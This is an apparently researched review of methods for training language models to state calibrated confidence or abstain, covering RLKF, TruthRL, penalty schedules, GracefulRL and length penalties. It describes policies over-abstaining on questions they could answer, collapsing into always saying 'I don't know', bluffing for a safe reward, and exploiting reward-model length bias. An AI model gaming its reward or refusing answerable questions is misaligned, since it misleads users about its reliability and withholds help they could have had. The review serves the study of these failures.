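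The improvement carried over to science exam questions and to biomedical questions written by experts, although those tests used only simulated readers. In a harder test, the policy wrote biographies of 500 people, which it had not been trained to do. Band and colleagues had Claude 2 split each biography into separate claims, check them against Wikipedia and convert phrases of doubt into probabilities, using typical values from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases. By this measure too, the calibrated policy had a lower ECE than the policy trained only to be factual, and a larger share of its claims were true.

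Band and colleagues attribute part of that gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In a published example about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the factual policy gives 1981 as the year he joined the Williams team. The calibrated policy assigns 50% confidence to the claim that he designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus" and gives no dates. It also expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa.

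## Rewarding abstention without teaching the model to avoid questions

Readers can decide from a policy's stated confidence whether an answer is reliable enough to use. They can't do this when the policy replies "I don't know", so its developer has to choose how reliable an answer must be and train the policy to abstain when its answer would fall short. After this training, the policy may still guess, or it may say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

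*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that answers questions and supports each answer with a quote from a document. Its developers trained the policy to always answer, and used a separate reward model, trained on preferences, to decide when to abstain. If the reward model's score for an answer fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know" instead. They found that a single threshold worked well for all questions, which is a little surprising because the usual training for a reward model doesn't make scores comparable across questions. Developers can also adjust the threshold to change how often the system abstains, without retraining it. But the policy doesn't learn its own limits, so the system needs the reward model every time it answers.

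### Reward models that prefer "I don't know"

In 2024, two teams trained reward models to score "I don't know" above an answer, but only on questions the policy couldn't answer. Labelers don't know which questions a policy can answer, so both teams built their preference pairs from the policy's own answers.

In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduce reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They wanted a reward model that ranks a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For arithmetic questions, which a calculator can check, they sampled several answers from Llama 2 Chat 7B and made one preference pair per question.

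| Sampled answers | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| All right | A right answer | "I don't know" |
| Some right | A right answer | A wrong answer |
| None right | "I don't know" | A wrong answer |

For GSM8K's school mathematics problems, preferences were based on agreement among samples instead of reference answers. If more than half of the samples gave the same answer, answering was preferred to "I don't know". Otherwise, "I don't know" was preferred. This method fails whenever the policy makes the same mistake every time.

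Xu and colleagues first trained the reward model on ordinary helpfulness data. It scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer on only 27% of the GSM8K questions that the policy couldn't answer, so training a policy against it would have tended to reward guessing. Adding the new pairs raised this to 65%, but on questions that the policy could answer, the share where the reward model ranked the right answer first fell from 95% to 71%. On arithmetic, where the labels came from real answers, the reward model ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer on 85% of the questions that the policy couldn't answer, and ranked the right answer first on 88% of those it could.

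They then trained the policy with PPO. Each cell of the table gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, no system prompt | 36 / 5 / 59 | 25 / 2 / 74 | 59 / 2 / 39 |
| Llama 2 Chat, cautious system prompt | 24 / 45 / 31 | 10 / 54 / 36 | 42 / 21 / 36 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 27 / 32 / 41 | 17 / 26 / 57 | 52 / 12 / 37 |
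| PPO, RLKF reward model | 32 / 56 / 12 | 17 / 43 / 40 | 50 / 32 / 18 |

A policy that abstained at random would give fewer answers, but the same share of them would be right. An increase in that share shows that the policy abstains more often on questions it would have got wrong. Compared with no system prompt, RLKF raised the share of answers that were right from 38% to 73% on arithmetic and from 60% to 74% on TriviaQA, but only from 25% to 30% on GSM8K, where the labels came from agreement. On GSM8K, Xu and colleagues got a better result without this training by sampling ten answers and abstaining when they disagreed. This method answered 20% of questions correctly and 23% incorrectly, but used ten times the computation per question.

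Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set a much stricter threshold for their Idk dataset. In their main experiments, a TriviaQA question counted as known only if all ten answers sampled from the same Llama model were right. By this standard, 45% of the test questions were known. They fine-tuned the model on half of the training questions, with its own right answers as targets for known questions and a fixed "I am not sure" reply as the target for unknown ones. They built preference pairs from the other half. A right answer was preferred to the fixed reply on known questions, and the fixed reply was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. They used these pairs to train a reward model and ran PPO against it. They also tried DPO on such pairs, and a simpler method that samples ten replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

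| Method | Right answers | Abstained on unknown questions | Wrong answers and over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.6% | 46.2% | 25.2% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 23.5% |
| Best of ten replies | 38.4% | 40.6% | 21.0% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 22.1% |

Fine-tuning alone made the policy abstain on about 43% of the questions whose answers it knew, or 19% of all test questions. The three methods that used preference pairs recovered most of these lost correct answers, probably because the pairs for known questions directly mark "I don't know" as the worse reply.

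### How labels cause over-abstention

The rule for labelling questions affects how often the policy abstains, even before any reward is applied. Cheng and colleagues' rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, so it would almost certainly teach the policy to abstain on the Tartu question, which the policy gets right 60% of the time. A policy would fail this test even on most questions it gets right 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues' rule for questions with reference answers would pair 1632 with 1802 and leave out "I don't know".

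Cheng and colleagues report that stricter thresholds made their policies more truthful, but this follows partly from how they measure truthfulness. They count an abstention as truthful if the question is labeled "unknown", and a stricter threshold gives more questions that label. In the Natural Questions test, 75% of questions were labeled "unknown", so a policy that abstained on every question would have scored 75%, higher than the trained policies, which scored between 65% and 72%.

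Labels made for one model also work badly for another. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels made from Mistral's answers, over-abstention rose from 19% to 28% of all questions. Labels from a third model, Baichuan, raised it to 36%, and Llama answered only 9% of the questions correctly. Both label sets marked more questions as unknown, so Llama learned to abstain more often, as well as on the wrong questions.

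Fine-tuning on "I don't know" also makes models abstain on subjects that the labels never covered. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on arithmetic alone, it abstained on 80% of GSM8K problems. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. The training questions were factual ones that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91% of GSM8K problems and got 2% right, although it had solved 83% before. Fine-tuning only raises the probability of the target reply. Unlike reinforcement learning, it never tries both replies to the same question, so it gives the model no signal that abstaining has replaced a right answer.

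### Putting a price on wrong answers

A developer can avoid these labels by stating what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The last column of the table gives the average reward for answering the Tartu question, where p is 60%.

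| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.20 |
| 5 | 83% | −1.40 |
| 10 | 91% | −3.40 |
| 20 | 95% | −7.40 |

The best policy answers "1632" when L is 1 and abstains when L is 2 or more. If abstaining earns a reward of a, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (a + L) ÷ (1 + L), so a small bonus for "I don't know" raises the threshold, as a larger penalty for mistakes does. Training sets a single threshold for the policy, whereas a policy that states calibrated probabilities lets each user choose a threshold later.

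### How right-or-wrong rewards remove abstention

The first row of the table is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which favours guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured its effect on models that had some tendency to abstain. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then gave them three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets contained mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third, SelfAware, contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Abstention fell for every model on every set. On UMWP, one of the mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards.

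The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting a key fact or making it vague. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mix.

| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
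| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain, though the smallest did so only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, but it reached ten points on the AMC contest, though that test has only 40 problems.

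Shi and two colleagues also conclude that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge, but their reward doesn't teach that. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" still earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so the best policy is to guess at every hard problem that seems complete. The reward can teach a model to spot defective questions. The SelfAware result is also hard to interpret because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had started to abstain on every factual question would also have scored 99%. The team checked a sample of o3-mini's problems by hand and about 13% failed, so the training probably rewarded "I don't know" on some problems that had a solution.

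### Policies trained at a fixed price

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, trains with GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same question. If the reward only separated right answers from everything else, an abstention and a wrong answer in the same group would get the same score, so training wouldn't favor either one. TruthRL gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the policy learns to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.

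Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. In some runs, the models were also given retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four tests.

| Policy | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
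| | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama, no documents | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% |
| | Right or wrong | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| | TruthRL | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen, no documents | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
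| | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

The right-or-wrong reward again removed almost all abstention. TruthRL restored it but gave up between 12 and 22 right answers for every 100 extra abstentions, compared with the right-or-wrong policies. That loss is reasonable, since abstaining is worthwhile if the answer would have been right less than half the time.

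On some tests the TruthRL policies still answered too often. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, a policy that always abstains scores 0. The TruthRL policies scored slightly below that in 5 of 16 cases, including all four on MuSiQue. Training on CRAG had taught them to abstain on most MuSiQue questions, but fewer than half of the answers they did give were right.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for "I don't know", and concluded that 0 is best. But they judged all three policies by a measure that gives an abstention 0. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the policy trained with 0.5 would have beaten the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. In another variation, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This made the policy slightly worse on average, which they attribute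 to the labels for these questions staying fixed while the policy got better at answering.

Xu and colleagues had tried the same reward of 1, 0 and −1 on arithmetic in 2024, with much less success. Their policy answered 28% of questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, much worse than the one trained with the RLKF reward model. They ran PPO on only a few thousand questions, so the reward may not have caused the poor result.

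In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 20, a training method they called Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether prompting alone would make models abstain. The prompts told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they could abstain, and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty.

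Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. A third of the puzzles were hard.

| Penalty L | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Abstained on nearly all hard puzzles, under 1% wrong |
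| 20 | Abstained on everything |

Results on competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, were less clear-cut. At L = 1, the policy got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, compared with about 88.6% and 11.4% at L = 0. At L = 10, only 2.75% of its replies were wrong, but it abstained on 34% of problems and gave up roughly 75 right answers for every 100 abstentions. Those abstentions still made sense on average, because at L = 10 an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 91% likely to be right.

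No single policy was best at every penalty level. The puzzle policy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 when mistakes were not penalized and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The one trained at L = 10 averaged 0.56 at a penalty of 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one policy to follow a penalty stated in the prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the effect was weak.

When a policy abstained in these experiments, it had often failed one attempt at a problem it could have solved on another. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the L = 1 puzzle policy again each time it abstained, the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. A developer who reads every "I don't know" as a gap in knowledge would underestimate what this policy can solve, though a user who asks only once still gets no answer.

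### Why training can miss the intended policy

The policy with the highest average reward uses the threshold L ÷ (1 + L), but training may never reach that policy. At L = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, although the best policy would presumably have kept answering the easiest ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains how this kind of collapse happens.

Adding L to all three rewards changes none of the comparisons between them. A wrong answer then pays 0, abstaining always pays b = L, and a right answer pays r = 1 + L. If the policy's answers are right with probability p, answering pays p × r on average. Whenever a GRPO group contains both abstentions and answers, training tends to reinforce the abstentions if b is larger than p × r. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that training collapses into abstention if

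p × r ÷ b < 1

where p is the accuracy before reinforcement learning starts. The formula is the same as the threshold for a single answer, but here p is an average over all questions.

Their abstention experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers to the training problems were right. At that accuracy, abstaining and answering earn the same average reward when L = 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3. The penalties in the last two rows are approximate, calculated from the ratios they report.

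| Penalty L | Abstaining pays | Answering pays on average | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | Should keep answering |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 | Predicted threshold |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.94 | The one run kept answering |
| 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 0.78 | Both runs collapsed |

Collapse here means that the policy answered at most 20% of new problems. It is hard to reverse because once nearly every reply in a group is "I don't know", the replies all earn the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from.

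The run at 0.94 survived although it started slightly below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that training also improves the answers. At L = 2.9, answering earns more reward than abstaining once accuracy passes 74%, and the policy can reach that accuracy if it still answers often enough to learn. They tested this idea on a logic task, using a control that rewarded attempts at random, at the policy's starting success rate, so improving earned no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed. With the real check, five runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse. They did not run a control like this for abstention.

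At L = 9, a collapse into abstaining on every problem is a failure only if the policy could have picked out some problems that it solves more than 90% of the time. If it can't separate the problems it will solve from those it won't, it should abstain on all of them, because answering everything would earn an average reward of −2. Bottman and Oblomkov's measure doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts only the share of problems answered. A policy that answers everything gets a perfect score, even if it should have abstained on some.

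The results of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fit the prediction well. The researchers trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various amounts for "I don't know". Before training, about 48% of Granite-3.3-2B's answers and about 71% of Qwen-3-4B's were right. The ratio in the table comes from applying Bottman and Oblomkov's formula to those figures.

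| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Ratio | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.5 | 1.92 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 1.28 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| | 0 | 0.96 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 2.82 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 1.88 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| | 0 | 1.41 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| | 0.3 | 1.09 | 48% | 10% | 41% |

Granite abstained on most questions as soon as the ratio fell below 1, while Qwen, whose ratio never fell below 1, kept answering. The same reward of 0.3 therefore produced a useful policy in one model and a useless one in the other. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

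The rule is less reliable when questions vary a lot. In TruthRL, about 39% of Qwen's answers to CRAG questions without documents were right before training. That gives a ratio of 0.78, the same as in the collapsed GSM8K runs. But after training it still answered a third of the questions, and 74% of those answers were right. It had apparently learned which questions to attempt before the pressure to abstain became dominant. The training algorithm may also have helped. Wei and colleagues used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out, and they calculate that the division moves the threshold.

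Training can also fail because the policy almost never abstains to begin with. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where it had said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. The reward therefore had few abstentions to reinforce, and the trained policy got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. In another run, they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the examples, and lowered the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to −0.5. This policy got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues compare it with the untrained model and report half as many mistakes for a modest loss of accuracy. Compared with the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, it got 31 percentage points fewer right and 8 points fewer wrong.

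### Keeping the policy answering

Since accuracy rises during training, a developer can begin with a price that favours answering and make it stricter later. Bottman and Oblomkov call this schedule "generous, then cut":

1. Train at a price where p × r ÷ b is above 1, so that the policy keeps answering and improves.
2. Measure its accuracy again, and switch to the intended price once the ratio at that price is above 1 too.

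For their GSM8K model, this would mean starting with a penalty such as 1 and raising it to 2.9 when accuracy passes 74%. The penalty could not be raised to 9 until accuracy passed 90%, which a model of this size might never reach.

The schedule was tested only on the logic task, where the policy has to say whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Claiming that the statement follows is the safe reply, because it always earns b, even without a proof, so the policy can bluff. The honest reply is that the statement doesn't follow, and this earns r only if the policy correctly lists everything that does. In the harder version of the task, when a model was trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start, its share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%. When the model was first rewarded only for valid proofs and lists, its success rate rose from 66% to 77%.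 Its share of honest verdicts then stayed at or above 67% in all three runs at the same final ratio. The same arithmetic applies to over-abstention, but whether the schedule also prevents it is an open question.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. It gives a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for a mistake, so answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of success is above c. In a small maze game, ordinary algorithms ended up always taking the fallback when c was 0.3 or more, and never taking it when c was 0.1. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. As the probability of one reply approaches 1, the updates shrink in proportion to the probability left for the others, so a policy that abstains 99% of the time recovers very slowly even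 when answering would earn more reward.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of a mistake)

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the policy to attempt answers. A right answer counts for more when the group contains few of them. Suppose c is 0.4 and a group of eight replies has one right answer, six abstentions and one mistake. Under the plain reward, the right answer scores 2.5 times as much as an abstention. Under GracefulRL, leaving out a small smoothing term, the right answer scores 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 7 = 0.66 and each abstention scores 0.4 ÷ 7 = 0.06, so the right answer scores about 11 times as much.

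The logarithms also change which policy is best. If the chance of being right, p, is at least c, the policy should still always answer. Below c, the plain reward favours abstaining every time, but the new objective is highest when the policy answers with probability (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p). On the Tartu question with c at 0.8, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, so the policy would answer half the time. The method avoids collapse partly because it allows some answers that the stated threshold would rule out.

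Arora and colleagues trained one policy at five values of c, with a sentence in the prompt setting how cautious it should be. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, 8.9% of its replies at c = 0.8 were wrong, compared with 79.1% under a right-or-wrong reward, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. But that success rate was at most about 18%, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, short of the 80% that c = 0.8 implies. Under the plain reward, abstaining on every problem would have averaged 0.80, while this policy averaged at most about 0.76. A developer who prefers the GracefulRL policy to always abstaining therefore values solved problems more highly than c = 0.8 implies.

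A fixed price has one more weakness, which is that it pays the same for every abstention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, looked at Natural Questions that Llama-3-8B had declined and sampled further replies. On some of these questions, most of the answers it did give were right. Their method makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other replies in the same group. It uses the right and wrong answers there to estimate the probability that the policy's accuracy on the question is below 50%, then sets

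reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2 × that probability − 1)

Suppose a group of eight replies to a question includes two abstentions. If five of the other six replies are right, the probability that the policy's accuracy on the question is below 50% is about 6%, and each abstention earns −0.44. If five of the six are wrong, each abstention earns 0.44. The policy is therefore penalized for abstaining on a question that it usually gets right. The estimate also changes as the policy improves, unlike the fixed labels in the earlier methods. Answers earn 1 if right and −1 if wrong, minus a Brier penalty based on the probabilities of the words in the reply.

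Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL achieved higher accuracy on answered questions than strong baselines across three question sets, and cut average ECE by 31%. However, it can't recover a policy that has collapsed into always abstaining. If every reply in a group is an abstention, there are no answers to estimate accuracy from, every reply gets a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

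## Shortening answers without making the model overconfident

Training a policy to write shorter answers also discourages hedging, because hedges add length. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think it was" adds about ten tokens to "1632". Developers often want shorter answers because training against a reward model tends to make them longer, whether or not the extra text is useful.

### Length bias

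*Length bias* is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. It comes from the preference data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

Suppose a reward model learned nothing from such data except that longer answers win 57.1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score the longer answer ln(0.571 ÷ 0.429) = 0.29 points higher. That is a small lead, but the policy can collect it on almost any prompt by writing more. The KL penalty does little to stop this. The policy with the highest reward after the penalty multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by

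e^(difference in score ÷ β)

With β at 0.02, a lead of 0.29 points multiplies the odds by more than a million. Training normally stops long before the odds shift that much, but every step makes longer answers more likely.

Singhal and colleagues documented the effect in 2023 and also tried balancing the preference data by length. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between long answers, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Either the reward model had learned little besides length, or balancing removed useful information too. The second explanation is quite possible, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

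In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a small second model alongside the reward model to learn the effect of length so that the reward model wouldn't, then discarded the second model before PPO. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than one trained with an ordinary reward model. In one comparison, human judges preferred the policy with shorter answers 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

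Some recent reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias on school math problems from GSM8K, using three solutions to each: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a right one averaging 171, and a padded version of the right one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The old OpenAssistant model picked the right solution much more often when it was padded, but padding made several newer models more likely to choose the wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

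The direction of the bias can also depend on the prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B was among the models that overcorrected in mathematics, but on the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2, its scores still rose with length. The rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. Some of that correlation may reflect better answers, because RewardBench 2 doesn't hold quality fixed. Adding a length penalty to such a reward model might reduce a bias toward long answers on some prompts but worsen a bias toward short answers on others.

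### Padding, doubt and hedges

A long answer can also mean that the model doesn't know. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 language models questions whose reference answers were at most three words long, and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Even GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time on average.

The table shows average recall for the 14 models. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Extra words can't lower recall, so it favours verbose replies.

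| Questions | Recall, concise replies | Recall, verbose replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper (research papers) | 63% | 42% |
| LongBench (facts spread over several documents) | 51% | 42% |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 39% | 30% |
| Natural Questions, with 30 documents | 55% | 45% |
| MMLU, rewritten to need a written answer | 66% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues found that verbose replies had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. They also measured uncertainty in four models, using the probabilities of the words in the reply for three open models and the differences among repeated replies for a closed one. Uncertainty rose with length in all four.

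One suggested explanation for why models write more when they are unsure is that they start their answers differently. When a model is sure of the answer, the first word of that answer is clearly more probable than the other possible next words. When the model is unsure, the probabilities are flatter, and it picks a safe opening, such as repeating the question. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

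Hard questions probably cause both longer replies and more mistakes, so these results don't show that length itself makes answers worse. The threshold is also very low, so the comparison is between answers of two or three words and answers of a phrase or sentence. We can infer little from it about whether a 200-token answer contains more doubt than a 150-token one.

Most of the verbose replies were not honest hedges, either. One model, asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, replied "It is very large". Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes. Neither reply expresses uncertainty, although a careful reader might infer it from the vagueness or the list.

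A policy might therefore write a long answer because the reward model favors padding, because the policy is uncertain, or because the answer states that uncertainty. A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount per token in all three cases. If training cuts the list of costumes to "a pig", the model has no more information about the right answer, but the reader loses a sign that the answer is a guess.

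### What a length penalty charges for doubt

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points. Under the earlier rule, hedging raises the expected score when p < b ÷ (a + b), where *a* is the number of points a hedge takes from a right answer and *b* is the number it adds to a wrong one. The penalty for the extra tokens raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount. With the invented scores used before (a = 1 and b = 2), the threshold changes as follows.

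| λ | Price of a ten-token hedge | Hedging pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 53% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 40% |

A policy with a 60% chance of knowing when the University of Tartu opened would hedge if there were no length penalty. At either of the other penalty settings, it would stop hedging even though it would be no more likely to be right.

But the penalty favors abstention. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points, while "I don't know" loses less than half a point. Unless the reward model scores abstention much lower, abstaining earns the higher reward. Miao and colleagues (2025) may have seen this happen. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao's team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a penalty of this form. GPT-4's ratings of the policy's answers still fell late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed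 to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but didn't count refusals with and without the penalty.

A length penalty doesn't directly favour one stated confidence over another, because "I'm 60% confident" and "I'm 100% confident" are the same length. If the penalty makes a policy state higher confidence, it must do so indirectly.

### Testing a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such an effect in twelve training runs. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 and answers cut off at 256 tokens.

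No training prompt was written to ask for a confidence score. The researchers measured confidence after training, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, by asking for a best guess and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets where the changes matter most.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
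|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 [194–212] | 188 [181–195] | 170 [161–179] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78–0.82] | 0.82 [0.80–0.83] | 0.84 [0.82–0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53–0.58] | 0.52 [0.47–0.57] | 0.41 [0.29–0.52] |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23–0.28] | 0.30 [0.26–0.34] | 0.41 [0.32–0.50] |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71–0.74] | 0.71 [0.67–0.74] | 0.65 [0.62–0.69] |
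| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

At λ = 8, the policy wrote answers 17% shorter than without the penalty. It also got fewer trivia questions right, stated slightly higher confidence and was worse at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence, accuracy or AUROC. This comparison strengthens the experiment because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of RLHF in general.

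The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because the policy made more mistakes. Falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the increase and rising confidence for 0.04. A reader would notice many more mistakes, stated with about the same confidence as before.

The size of the accuracy loss is very uncertain. The interval at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, while sampling error with 1,000 questions would give a single run a margin of only about 3 points. The four runs must therefore have differed a lot, so the penalty may do severe damage in some runs and little in others. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

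Lamparth and colleagues also checked for sycophancy, since sycophantic answers can be shorter. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training runs, though, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned a right answer when the user objected. The rate was 58% without the penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8.

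The runs are better evidence about forcing answers below their usual length than about removing a length bias. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because of the 256-token limit. At λ = 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. A developer whose policy's answers have doubled in length, and who only wants to undo that growth, may not see the same harm.

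### Did the policy lose its hedges?

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as *reward bias substitution*. On their account, a reward model has several biases at once, and when one is penalized, the policy exploits those that remain. A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers, so the policy shifts toward another trait that the reward model scores highly, in this case confidence. Dropping hedges makes answers sound more confident and also raises the reward, because hedges use tokens and the reward model already scores them lower.

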